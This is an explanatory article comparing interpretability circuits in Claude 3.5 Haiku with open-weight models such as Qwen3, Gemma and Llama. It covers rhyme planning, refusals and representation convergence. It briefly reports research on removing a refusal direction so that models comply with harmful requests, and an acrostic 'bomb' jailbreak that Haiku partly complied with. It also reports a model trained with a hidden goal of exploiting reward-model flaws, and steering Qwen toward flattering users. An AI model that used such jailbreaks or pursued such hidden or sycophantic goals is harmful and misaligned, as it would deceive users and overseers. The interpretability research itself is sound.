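The method can change the description of a circuit, since the 2023 study of "greater than" and Goodfire's replication gave different accounts of the same model, GPT-2 small. If one result had come from GPT-2 and the other from Claude, readers could easily have concluded that the models compare years differently. A fair comparison of addition would need to use the same method on both models, with transcoders of similar quality.

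### Familiar names

In Haiku, the "can't answer" features are active by default on any chat-style prompt, and familiar names switch them off. When Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues activated the "known answer" features on the question about Michael Batkin, an invented person, Haiku named a seemingly random sport. When they suppressed those features on the question about Michael Jordan, it sometimes answered with words like "Hypothetical". But activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make it decline the Jordan question. The interventions also had to be strong compared with normal activations, so the researchers had probably found only part of the circuit.

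The circuit also helps explain a mistake Haiku made when asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It gave a well-known paper that he didn't write. Several of the features for known names and answers were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer. Recognizing the name had apparently been enough to turn off the default refusal, even though Haiku couldn't correctly name one of his papers.

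Javier Ferrando and others had already found a partial counterpart in the open-weight Gemma 2 models. They used sparse autoencoders to find features for known and unknown names, and showed by intervention that these features affect whether a model treats a question as one it can answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues present their own result as confirmation of this one. The features and their effect match, but autoencoder features don't show how that effect is produced. It isn't clear from this work whether Gemma also defaults to "can't answer" until a familiar name turns that default off.

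### Refusals

Haiku refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, because mixing them produces a toxic gas. It will advertise either one alone, so the refusal requires an inference about the mixture. To see how general the refusal circuit is, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues drew graphs for 200 harmful requests and found several dozen features that consistently influenced refusals. Some are active on a particular danger, such as a backdoor in a computer system, mostly in ordinary text. These promote others that are active on harmful requests in general, mostly in chats. The researchers suspect that the model learns about particular dangers from ordinary text, and that fine-tuning then connects them to a general category of harmful requests.

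The best-known result for open models is about the end of this process. In 2024, Andy Arditi and others found that a single direction in the residual stream largely controls refusal in 13 open-weight chat models. Removing it made the models comply with harmful requests. The result doesn't show which earlier features lead to refusal, or whether open models also combine particular dangers into a general category. The refusal features in Haiku form several groups, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that one direction is too simple a description of refusal.

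Open transcoders may also lack the necessary features. Anthropic found that transcoders trained only on ordinary text had very few refusal features. Someone who traces a refusal with such a transcoder would probably see error nodes where Haiku's graph has a "harmful request" feature, and could wrongly conclude that the open model works differently.

### Planning a rhyme in Claude

The most detailed comparison is about rhyme. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues gave Haiku this line of a couplet:

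"He saw a carrot and had to grab it,"

Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" had an important group of features on the newline token, before the second line had begun, although the researchers had expected Haiku to write most of the line first and look for a rhyme at the end. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", and these promoted "rabbit" at the end of the line.

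When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the newline, Haiku often ended the next line with "habit" instead. Suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" while activating a "green" feature from another poem raised the probability of "green", which doesn't rhyme, but only when they made the change at the newline.

The plan also affected the words in between. In the graph for "like", the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which fit "like a starving rabbit". With "rabbit" suppressed, the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit", which has no comparison. In a random sample of 25 other poems, the researchers inserted "rabbit" or "green" at the planning position, and the line ended with the inserted word in 70% of cases, though at least one of the listed successes ended with a related word instead ("a timid hare").

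*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, by Hanna and Ameisen, distinguishes forward planning from backward planning. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the same representation also makes the model write a context that leads up to that word. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent Austin by the time it reaches "Texas", and this may cause it to say "Austin" two words later. This is only forward planning, because the model would have written "is" anyway.

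Hanna and Ameisen define both in terms of causes because detecting a future word inside a model is weak evidence that the model planned it. If a model always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe (a small classifier trained on the model's activations) could predict its later output, although counting requires no plan. They also tested this with a story task in which models had to introduce a new animal. A probe could often predict the animal from the activations on the prompt's last token, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy) of 0.6 to 0.7 for Llama 3 8B. But when they replaced those activations with ones from a prompt that led to a different animal, fewer than 10% of the stories switched to that animal.

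### Planning one word ahead in Qwen3

Hanna and Ameisen tested the simplest kind of planning with sentences like "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "an accountant", and a model needs some idea of the word that follows to choose correctly between "a" and "an". They tested five Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters on 458 descriptions, 105 of which needed "an". They scored the two articles separately because a model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time.

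The two smallest models always wrote "a". The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models got some of the "an" sentences right, and only the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of them. In the 14-billion-parameter model's graphs, features for "accountant" promote features for "say an", which promote "an". This path is like the one from "rabbit" to "like" in Haiku, but it covers a much shorter distance.

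Setting the planning features to zero made correct "an" answers less likely, and multiplying them by five on sentences the model had got wrong made "an" much more likely. Random features gave no such improvement. The improvement largely disappeared when all the other features were frozen, leaving only the direct effect of the "accountant" features on "an". Much of the effect therefore passes through the "say an" features in between.

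These interventions also worked on the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, so those models contain an incomplete form of the circuit. When they failed on an "an" sentence, they had far fewer active planning features than when they succeeded. The 14-billion-parameter model had many whether it failed or succeeded.

The model size at which planning appears depends on the task. In "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the next word should be "is", because one dog remains. Models with 8 billion or more parameters got this right every time. Smaller ones often wrote "there are 1 dog", so they could subtract but didn't use the result in time to choose the verb. On a Spanish task that required choosing between "el" and "la", no model got more than 60% of the "la" cases right, and few planning features were active. Chinese nouns need particular measure words, like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". Swapping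 the planned noun produced the expected measure word in 20% to 52% of cases, and the rate mostly rose with model size.

Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn planning piecemeal, starting with common and useful cases. Finding that Qwen3 or Claude plans on one task is therefore weak evidence about untested tasks. They did not run these one-word tests on Haiku, so the comparison with Claude depends on the couplets.

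### Rhyming couplets in Qwen3

Hanna and Ameisen gave each Qwen3 model 985 opening lines on 43 topics and asked it to complete the couplets. They had generated the lines with Qwen3-32B and filtered them by hand. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time, or 80% counting rhymes in which only the vowel matched, such as "craze" and "page". They drew graphs for up to 100 successful couplets per model.

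The larger models usually begin the second line with little planning. Partway through, features for "near the end of a line of poetry" cause attention heads to attend to the end of the first line and copy the rhyme sound forward, and the model then outputs a word with that sound. Unlike Haiku's "rabbit" features, the rhyme features represent sounds, often with one for the vowel and another for the final consonant.

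Several interventions support this account. Activating the "near the end" features early in the second line made every model except the smallest rhyme more than two tokens too soon. Suppressing them brought the rhyming rate below 20% on couplets the models had previously rhymed correctly. Suppressing the "end of line" features on the first line, which determine where the attention heads attend, lowered the rate just as far.

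To test forward planning, the researchers multiplied the rhyme features at the end of the first line by −3 and activated those from another couplet at 7 times their normal value. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, or up to 60% counting vowel-only rhymes. The rate for Haiku was 70%, but the two rates aren't directly comparable. The Haiku experiment inserted a single word, while this one inserted a sound that many words share, using a rule that the researchers estimate misses many of the rhyme features.

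The backward test was less successful. Hanna and Ameisen steered a model towards the new rhyme while it wrote the second line, then removed the last word and had the model finish the line again with the steering still on. They also had it finish the original second line this way. If steering had made the model write towards the new rhyme, it should have produced that rhyme more often from the steered line, but it was equally likely to do so from either line. With the steering off, the model finished the steered line with the old rhyme nearly 60% of the time, so the words in the middle still suited the old rhyme fairly well.

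Steering did change those words. In the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, the steered lines diverged from the originals earlier than randomly sampled lines did, but the changes did little to prepare for the new rhyme.

In a minority of graphs, the 14-billion-parameter model activated a feature for a specific word shortly before writing it, such as "night" before "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen activated such features while models continued children's stories, and sometimes got suitable phrases like "had a recurring dream". But even with the largest model, only about 10% of the stories contained the target word, made sense up to that point, and had the preceding words adapted to fit it. This backward planning covered only a few words, whereas Haiku reworked most of a line.

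### Where other open models hold the rhyme

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) studied more models in *What's the plan?* and reached a more positive conclusion. They tested 23 open-weight models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and didn't use transcoders. For each pair of rhymes, such as "-ing" and "-ight", they averaged a model's activations over 85 lines ending in each sound, then added 1.5 times the difference to the model's activations at a single token. In most models, this steering produced the target rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed correctly.

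Maar and colleagues also tested backward planning. They deleted the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model complete the remaining line. For example, "And stood for years, enduring every" came from a couplet that rhymed with "trick". If models prepare for their rhymes, this line should end in the "-ick" sound more often than lines from other couplets do, and it did for every model. The team therefore concludes that planning is universal from 1 billion parameters upwards.

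This result may be consistent with Hanna and Ameisen's, because the two tests set different standards. Maar and colleagues asked whether a line favors its rhyme more than chance would, which a phrase like "enduring every" can do through its last few words. Hanna and Ameisen asked whether a newly inserted rhyme reshapes the line enough to beat the original wording. A model that prepares only in the last two or three words could pass the easier test and fail the harder one, and the local features in Qwen3 suggest that this happens. If so, Haiku differs from these open-weight models in how far ahead it plans.

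Changing the activations on the last word of the first line effectively gives the model a different word to rhyme with, so even a model that only looks back at that word when it reaches the rhyme would change its rhyme. An effect from changing the activations at the newline is better evidence of a plan, because the newline has no sound of its own, so the model must have stored something there.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared the last word of a couplet's first line with the newline after it in Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the newline. Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at the newline with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, this changed the rhyme in 63% of samples at the best layer, so the model was using the rhyme information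 there. Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 70B were not using it, since the replacement had almost no effect at any layer, while the same change at the last word of the first line worked throughout.

Around layer 30 of Gemma 3 27B, the effect on the rhyme moves from the last word to the newline. Ma and Rui traced most of this to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. At the newline, three of these heads put at least 95% of their attention on the last word. Replacing up to three of the five heads had almost no effect, but replacing all five changed the rhyme in 46% of samples. When they changed only what the heads read from the last word, the rhyme changed in 57% of samples, which is 90% of the effect of replacing everything at the newline.

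The closest open match for Haiku's planning position is a single model, Gemma. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since Llama 3.1 70B is more than twice as large and doesn't use the newline. The evidence is fairly thin. The 63% comes from five pairs of prompts with 20 samples each, the pairs ranged from 40% to 90%, and the confidence interval is 48% to 78%. The result shows that Gemma stores the rhyme early, but Ma and Rui didn't test whether it picks a specific word at the newline or writes the rest of the line towards that word. The five heads that copy from the last word could be moving only its sound.

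Attribution graphs could test this, since Gemma 3 27B has transcoders. If the graph for a Gemma couplet had features for candidate rhymes at the newline, and suppressing them changed the middle of the next line, the match with Claude Haiku would be much stronger.

### Claude findings with no open counterpart

Several of the Haiku findings have no close counterpart in an open model.

The clearest case of a Claude circuit that couldn't be studied in Qwen3 is reasoning backwards from a hint. Researchers asked Haiku for a calculation that included the cosine of 23423, which it can't work out in its head, and told it that they had got 4 as the answer by hand. The last step was to multiply by 5. Haiku wrote down 0.8 for the cosine, and its graph shows that this came from dividing 4 by 5. When the researchers suppressed the features for the hint or for the division, 0.8 became less likely. Hanna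 and Ameisen wanted to study cases like this in Qwen3, but the models with up to 14 billion parameters weren't good enough at such tasks to have a circuit for them.

Another finding is about a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get around a model's safety training, that hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of other words. Haiku spelled out the word letter by letter, but the graph had no step where it combined the letters and recognized the request. Haiku began to comply and refused only at the start of its next sentence. A prompt this specific may not work on any open model, so researchers would have to find a jailbreak that does before tracing it.

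Haiku also made a diagnosis without stating it. Given a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and pain on the right side of her abdomen, it suggested asking about vision problems. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the prompt never mentioned it. When the researchers suppressed them, Haiku suggested asking about reduced appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem. The diagnosis is an unstated intermediate step, like Texas between Dallas and Austin, so larger open models may well do this too. It probably hasn't been shown in open models because people have mostly traced ones too small to be interesting for medicine.

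The last finding came from a model that Anthropic had trained to have a hidden goal of pleasing the reward models used in training, including by catering to their known flaws. A feature for these flaws was active on all 100 short chat prompts that the researchers tried, but on only one of the same texts without the chat format. Suppressing it and related features cut the probability that the model would add a poem about the task itself, one of its odd habits, from about 48% to 12%. Outsiders could repeat this by training an open model the same way and then training a transcoder for it. The closest work so far is Shone and Dunlap's comparison of neurons before and after fine-tuning.

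A lack of transcoders used to be a more general obstacle. Hanna and Ameisen said they couldn't compare model families because no similarly capable models had transcoders. The Gemma 3 transcoders partly solve this. Another problem is that a graph normally starts from one output token, but a refusal or a hidden goal may not show up in any single word. Hanna and Ameisen suggest starting the graph from a direction in the model's activations that represents the behavior, and the *circuit-tracer* library now has a demo of this.

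| Behavior | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Open-weight models | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step questions | "Texas" leads to "Austin", alongside a shortcut | Same steps, shortcut and swap in Gemma 2 2B | Close |
| Antonyms in several languages | Researchers can change the operation, word and language separately | Researchers can turn off the language in Gemma 2 2B | Partial |
| Addition | One path for approximate size, one for the last digit | Rule-like neurons; numbers along a helix | Unclear, because the methods differ |
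| Familiar names | Known names turn off a default refusal | Features for known and unknown names in Gemma 2 | Features match, route unknown |
| Refusals | Particular dangers lead to a general "harmful request" | One direction largely controls refusal in 13 models | End of the process only |
| Choosing a rhyme early | Specific words at the newline | Rhyme stored at the newline in Gemma 3 27B; read from the first line's last word in Qwen3 and Llama 3 | Close in one model |
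| Writing towards the rhyme | Changes the wording of the whole line | Mostly the last few words in Qwen3 | Weak |
| Working back from a hint, a jailbreak, a diagnosis, a hidden goal | One or a few traced cases each | No close counterpart | None yet |

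## Why would different models learn the same mechanisms?

Few circuits have been compared closely between Claude and an open model, so the matches found so far can't show that matching is normal. Researchers could expect matches in cases nobody has compared if there were a general reason for separately trained models to learn the same mechanisms. The usual reason given is that most language models are transformers that learn to predict the next token from large, overlapping collections of text.

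### Three pressures toward one solution

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024), the best-known version of this argument, proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of the world, for three reasons. Fewer solutions work for many tasks than for one, so general-purpose models have less room to differ. Larger models can express more solutions, so the best one is more likely to be among them. Training also favors simple solutions over complicated ones that fit the data equally well.

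They also prove a version for an idealized world. Suppose a model learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together from random pairs. In the best solution, the dot product of the vectors for a and b is, up to a constant,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))].

Pointwise mutual information measures how much more often two events occur together than chance predicts. If thunder and lightning occur together 20 times as often as chance predicts, the value is log 20 ≈ 3. A model trained on descriptions of events and a model trained on pictures of them would learn the same value, so both would arrange the events in the same way. But the proof requires every event to have exactly one description and one picture, and no picture corresponds to "I believe in the freedom of speech". The proof also covers a different training objective from next-token prediction.

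To test the hypothesis on real models, Huh and colleagues compared nearest neighbors. For each input, they found the inputs with the closest vectors in each of two models and calculated the fraction that appeared in both lists. Among 78 vision models, those that did better on a range of tasks were more similar to each other. Better language models also agreed more with vision models, but the score only reached 0.16 out of 1, or an average of 1.6 shared neighbors in lists of ten. Two unrelated models would score about 0.01 on the 1,024 captioned images in this comparison, so the agreement is well above chance but far from complete.

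### What survives a correction for model size

Another common measure is centered kernel alignment, or CKA. If the rows of X and Y hold two models' vectors for the same inputs, with the averages subtracted, then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖).

CKA is 1 if one model's vectors are a rotated or rescaled version of the other's. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that it also rises with model size even when the models' representations are no more alike. Unrelated vectors get higher scores when they have more entries. Researchers also often report the best score over all pairs of layers, which gives deeper models more chances to score high.

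To correct for this, they shuffle one model's inputs so that the rows no longer correspond, and recalculate the score many times. If τ is the level that only 5% of the scores exceed, the corrected score is

(score − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if the score is below τ.

A raw score of 0.5 with τ = 0.4 becomes 0.17. Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of language and vision models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbor measure stayed near 0.85. As models improve, their representations become more similar in which inputs are neighbors, but there is little evidence that they become more similar in the distances between inputs.

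Two language models trained on overlapping text probably agree more than a language model and a vision model do, so these numbers aren't estimates for a pair like Qwen and Claude. The training procedure and objective also determine which kinds of agreement hold reliably between independent runs, according to *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026).

### Similar representations can feed different computations

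Two models could agree perfectly about neighbors and still use different mechanisms. For example, both might represent Texas when they read "Dallas", while only one uses that representation to find "Austin" and the other relies on the shortcut. Suppressing the Texas representation would then change only the first model's answer.

Different mechanisms can produce the same answers, as in clock arithmetic. A person might add 9 and 8 on a clock face by computing 9 + 8 = 17, then 17 − 12 = 5. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites a small transformer that learned a method based on Fourier transforms instead. Roughly, it turns the numbers into angles on a circle and adds the angles. Both methods are always right, so correct answers alone can't show which one a model uses.

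Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tried to separate representation from reasoning in 16 open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They gave the models 800 problems and split each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict whether the answer would be right. The average similarity between models' representations, measured by CKA, was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that models encode problems similarly but work out their answers differently.

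The evidence for this conclusion is mixed. Randomly initialized models scored 0.864, higher than the 0.612 for trained ones, so a high CKA can come from the architecture and inputs without any learning. The scores are also raw, which probably inflates the 0.875. The later drop is harder to dismiss, but some of it could come from the models' different vocabularies, since the last layers prepare specific tokens.

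Usama and Chang also tested whether the models share information about their own correctness. A probe trained on one model predicted whether another model's answer was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions that the probe relied on changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers. The models therefore shared little information about their correctness and made little use of it.

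### What "the same mechanism" can mean

If two models never have identical weights, it isn't obvious what it means for them to share a circuit. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways in which a mechanism in one model can correspond to a mechanism in another. Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, meet four of them:

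| Kind of correspondence | What the two models have in common | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Units that do the same job | Present in models of many sizes |
| Timing | The units appear at a similar point in training | Similar development in different models |
| Position | The units sit at a similar depth | Similar relative depth |
| Relations | The units connect to others in the same way | Work with an earlier head that attends to the previous token |
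| Weights | The units occupy a similar region of the space of possible weights | Not among the four |

The relations match partly by definition, since an induction circuit has to include the earlier head. Trott thinks two models probably only have to match in function to share a mechanism, and that the other correspondences are reasons for more confidence.

Trott studied heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Each size had nine versions, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The heads developed at nearly the same time in all of them, after about 2 billion tokens. Their growth curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between versions of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. This isn't a very demanding test, because any two curves that are flat, rise once and level off will correlate strongly. The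 heads' positions varied more, and in the smallest model the strongest heads appeared in layer 3 for some starting weights and in layer 4 for others. Trott measured only where the heads attended, so the experiment doesn't show that the models used them in the same way.

Induction heads are also a favorable case for finding the same mechanism in different models. Trott points out that copying a repeated sequence helps a model predict the next token, so there is reason to expect nearly any language model to learn it. There is much less reason to expect different models to share a refusal circuit, which depends on what each company decided its model should refuse.

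### Circuits that survive training and scaling

The main early evidence for shared circuits comes from Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They traced circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters throughout training on 300 billion tokens. The four tasks were completing the sentence about Mary and John, choosing a later year, matching a verb to its subject, and choosing a pronoun for a name. For each task and checkpoint, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

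The functions of individual attention heads changed during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head started copying the correct name after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. Another, which mapped each item in a sequence to the next, lost this ability late in training as a head six layers later became better at it. The model's performance held up throughout.

Tigges and colleagues also checked whether the method for completing the sentence about Mary and John changed during training. In this circuit, some heads detect that "John" is repeated, others use this to steer attention away from "John", and a last group raises the probability of "Mary". They measured each of these three steps by disabling its heads and dividing the effect by that of disabling everything that could have acted at that point. Most of these shares stayed above 50% as training continued,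 and those for the last step stayed above 70%. The shares were also high in models up to 2.8 billion parameters.

The 160-million-parameter Pythia model lacked one type of head that detects repeated names, and larger models generally had larger circuits. Heads that suppress repeated names also have opposite effects on performance in GPT-2 small and Pythia. In GPT-2 small they hurt performance by lowering the probability of the correct name, while in Pythia they help by suppressing the wrong one.

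This is good evidence that a circuit can carry over between sizes of one model family on simple tasks. It's weaker evidence about unrelated models, because every Pythia model has the same design and training data. Tigges and colleagues say that harder tasks might allow a greater variety of solutions.

### Matching features with a shared dictionary

To compare features across models from different companies, researchers train a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that reads two models at once. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, report the first use of one on models with different architectures. Both models process the same text. If x_A and x_B are their activations, then

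f = σ(½ (W_A x_A + W_B x_B))

x̂_A = D_A f, x̂_B = D_B f.

Each feature has one activation but two decoder vectors, one for each model. Comparing the lengths of the two vectors shows which model the feature belongs to:

R = ‖d_A‖ / (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖).

Lengths of 3 and 1 give 0.75. A value near 0.5 means the models share the feature, and a value near 1 means it belongs to model A. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses the same ratio to compare checkpoints from a single model's training.

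Crosscoders are biased toward finding shared features, because a feature that helps reconstruct both models reduces the training error more than one that helps reconstruct only one. When Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3-8B, even the 500 features most specific to Llama had an average R of only 0.89. They therefore reserved some features for each model in advance and fixed the other model's decoder vectors for these at zero. They chose the size of the reserved part (5% in their main example), so the proportion of shared features does not measure how much the models have in common.

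To check that the shared features correspond, they started with a direction that makes Llama flatter its users, which they had found without the crosscoder. They picked the shared features whose Llama vectors were most similar to this direction and averaged those features' Qwen vectors. Adding this average to Qwen's activations made Qwen flatter users in much the same way. So some directions in the two models have similar effects on behavior, at least for this trait.

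The reserved features included one for American exceptionalism in Llama and one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen. To test whether these features were exclusive to one model, the researchers trained a separate linear map from one model's activations to the other's. They used the map to translate each feature and had a language model judge whether the translated feature had the same effect. Translation failed more often for the reserved features than for the most one-sided features of an ordinary crosscoder. But on artificial data with known answers, the reserved part also labeled more shared concepts as exclusive.

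These comparisons cover only the middle layers of the two models. A crosscoder trained on one layer can't show whether a shared feature for flattery depends on different earlier features in each model.

### The same model can produce different features

Two models' features may also differ because of the dictionaries used to find them. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model and data and changed only the random starting weights. They counted two features as the same if they were each other's counterparts and both their encoder and decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 30% of features matched in dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% in dictionaries of about 33,000 features for the small Pythia-160M. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and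 longer training increased the overlap.

The unmatched features were often interpretable. One autoencoder had a clear feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the closest feature in the other was a vague one for short strings of characters inside longer words. An attribution graph based on the second autoencoder might have no node for the country names.

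Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) reach a less pessimistic conclusion in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found that, on average, a feature in one of them reappeared in about 75% of the others. Their test was easier, because it compared only decoder vectors, and their dictionaries were smaller. Most features reappeared in either nearly every run or almost none. The unstable ones were active less often and tended to represent details of spelling and punctuation. Removing them hardly affected the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones.

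The unstable features also covered much the same space in each run. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that one dictionary has the features (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has

(2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3.

The two sets of features each consist of perpendicular unit vectors and span the same three-dimensional space. But the highest cosine similarity between a feature in one set and a feature in the other is 0.67, so no pair passes a threshold of 0.7. Comparing whole groups of features instead of single features would show the overlap.

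*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* trained transcoders of several sizes on Gemma 3 4B. With about 32,000 features, roughly 30% had a strong match in a second run, and more than three quarters of these corresponded to one of the model's neurons. With a million features, only about 2% had a match, and about half of those corresponded to neurons. The most reproducible features are therefore often tied to a particular model's neurons, which have no fixed counterparts in another model.

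Circuits can also differ because of how researchers search for them. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) produced 330 circuits for the "greater than" task in GPT-2 small by varying the search settings. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 possible connections appeared in any circuit, so the circuits came from the same small part of the model, but only seven connections appeared in more than 80% of them. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) also found that circuits in GPT-2 small change with reasonable choices of method, though they vary less than random circuits of the same size.

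A comparison between two models needs a baseline, which comes from comparing two feature dictionaries for one of them. If two dictionaries for Llama share 30% of their features, a 25% match between Llama and Qwen would be close to the most the method can show. Without the baseline, the 25% match would suggest that the models mostly differ.

### Post-training and size

Even if models learn similar things from similar text, developers then train them further in different ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared gpt-oss-20B with a DeepSeek version of Qwen3-8B and found a feature in gpt-oss that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. This feature probably comes more from OpenAI's training than from ordinary text. The same training method can also affect two models differently. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compared models before and after several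 kinds of alignment training and found that improvement on a chat benchmark varied by model family, with little change for the small SmolLM. A circuit for refusals or flattery is therefore less likely to carry over to another model than one for grammar or copying.

Huh and colleagues expect large models to resemble each other more than small ones do, so their convergence argument gives the least support for using a small open model to explain a large closed one, which is the case where researchers most need it. The 70-million-parameter Pythia model never learned the task about Mary and John, so it has no circuit for that task to compare with a larger model's. The Pythia results suggest that once a model can do a task, larger versions use similar steps, but a larger model may also have learned other methods that the small one lacks.

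## How well does an open model explain a closed one when both are measured?

Outsiders already use open models to explain closed ones. For example, *RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) takes an answer from a closed model and uses a smaller open-weight model to calculate how much each part of the prompt contributed to it. This saves many paid queries, but it explains the closed model only if both models rely on the same parts of the prompt.

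*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues at Meta, 2026) tested how well an open model explains a closed one. Chlenski also co-wrote the transcoder paper by Dunefsky and colleagues. The team asked eleven models the same questions, deleted parts of the prompts, and measured how similarly the models' outputs changed. They did not use attribution graphs.

### What log-odds reveal about a closed model

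The log-odds that an outsider calculates from two log-probabilities also describe the model's internal state. Each token's logit is the dot product of the model's final vector z (after the last rescaling) and a fixed vector u for that token. For the answers "true" and "false", the log-odds are therefore

ℓ = log P(true) − log P(false) = z · (u_true − u_false) = z · v.

The weights fix v, so it is the same for every prompt. The log-odds are therefore the projection of the model's last-layer state z onto the direction of v, multiplied by the length of v. An outsider never sees z or v, but the log-odds give them one number about z, which may have thousands of entries.

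Deleting a sentence from the prompt changes the final vector from z to z′. The attribution of the sentence is the resulting change in log-odds:

Δℓ = ℓ(z) − ℓ(z′) = Δz · v.

Suppose a model gives "true" a probability of 0.6 and "false" a probability of 0.3, with the rest spread over other tokens. The log-odds are log(0.6 / 0.3) ≈ 0.693. If deleting a sentence reverses the two probabilities, the log-odds become −0.693, and the sentence's attribution is 0.693 − (−0.693) ≈ 1.39. The attribution is positive because the sentence raised the log-odds of "true".

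The same attribution can come from different internal changes, since

Δℓ = (length of Δz) × (length of v) × (cosine of the angle between them).

If v has length 2 and the deletion moves the final vector a distance of 5, the cosine must be 0.139. A move ten times as long at a right angle to v would not change the log-odds. A researcher with the weights can measure the distance and the angle separately, but an outsider can measure only their combined effect on the log-odds.

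### Four kinds of agreement

Chlenski and colleagues compare an open surrogate with a target model in four ways.

| Measure | What it compares | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction fidelity | The two models' log-odds on each prompt | Log-probabilities from both |
| Attribution fidelity | The two models' attributions for each deleted piece of text | Log-probabilities from both |
| Mechanistic fidelity | The same internal signal in both models, such as attention or the length of Δz | Weights of both |
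| Cross-level fidelity | An internal signal in the surrogate with the target's attributions | Weights of the surrogate, log-probabilities from the target |

Cross-level fidelity is the measure closest to what users of circuit tracing want, because it tests whether examining an open model's internals helps predict a closed model's behavior.

Each score is an r², the square of the correlation between two lists of numbers. It is 1 if a straight line converts one list exactly into the other and 0 if the lists have no linear relation. Differences in scale don't affect it, which helps because GPT-4.1's log-odds can exceed 30 while Llama 3.1 8B's stay below 10.

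There is also a theoretical reason to use r². Suppose a matrix A converted the surrogate's final vector into the target's, and that Aᵀ turned the target's direction v_T into a multiple c of the surrogate's direction v_S. Then

ℓ_T = (A z_S) · v_T = z_S · (Aᵀ v_T) = c (z_S · v_S) = c ℓ_S,

and r² would be 1. The same is true of the attributions. A low r² therefore rules out this simple correspondence between the two models, though they may still be similar in looser ways.

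### Eleven models and 27,516 deletions

The team ran five open-weight models: Llama 3.1 8B and the Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. It queried six others through interfaces that return log-probabilities: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick. The study counts all six as closed, but the three Llama models have public weights, and the team lacked the capacity to run the large ones. Only 15 of the 30 open-to-closed pairs involve a model whose weights are private.

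The main benchmark was BoolQ, which has 3,270 true-or-false questions about Wikipedia passages. The researchers told each model to answer only "true" or "false" and summed the first-token probabilities of nine variants of each answer (such as "True" and "TRUE"). They then deleted one sentence at a time, including sentences in the instructions and the question itself, and reran the model, for a total of 27,516 deletions per model. In a second experiment, they deleted single words, using a sample of 10,000.

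They also used ANLI, where the model judges whether a statement follows from a passage, and WinoGrande, where it picks which of two options fits a blank in a sentence. The table gives the median over the open-to-closed pairs.

| Benchmark | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, sentence deletions | 0.669 | 0.404 |
| BoolQ, word deletions | 0.672 | 0.130 |
| ANLI, three rounds | 0.410 to 0.475 | 0.203 to 0.239 |
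| WinoGrande | 0.198 | 0.128 |

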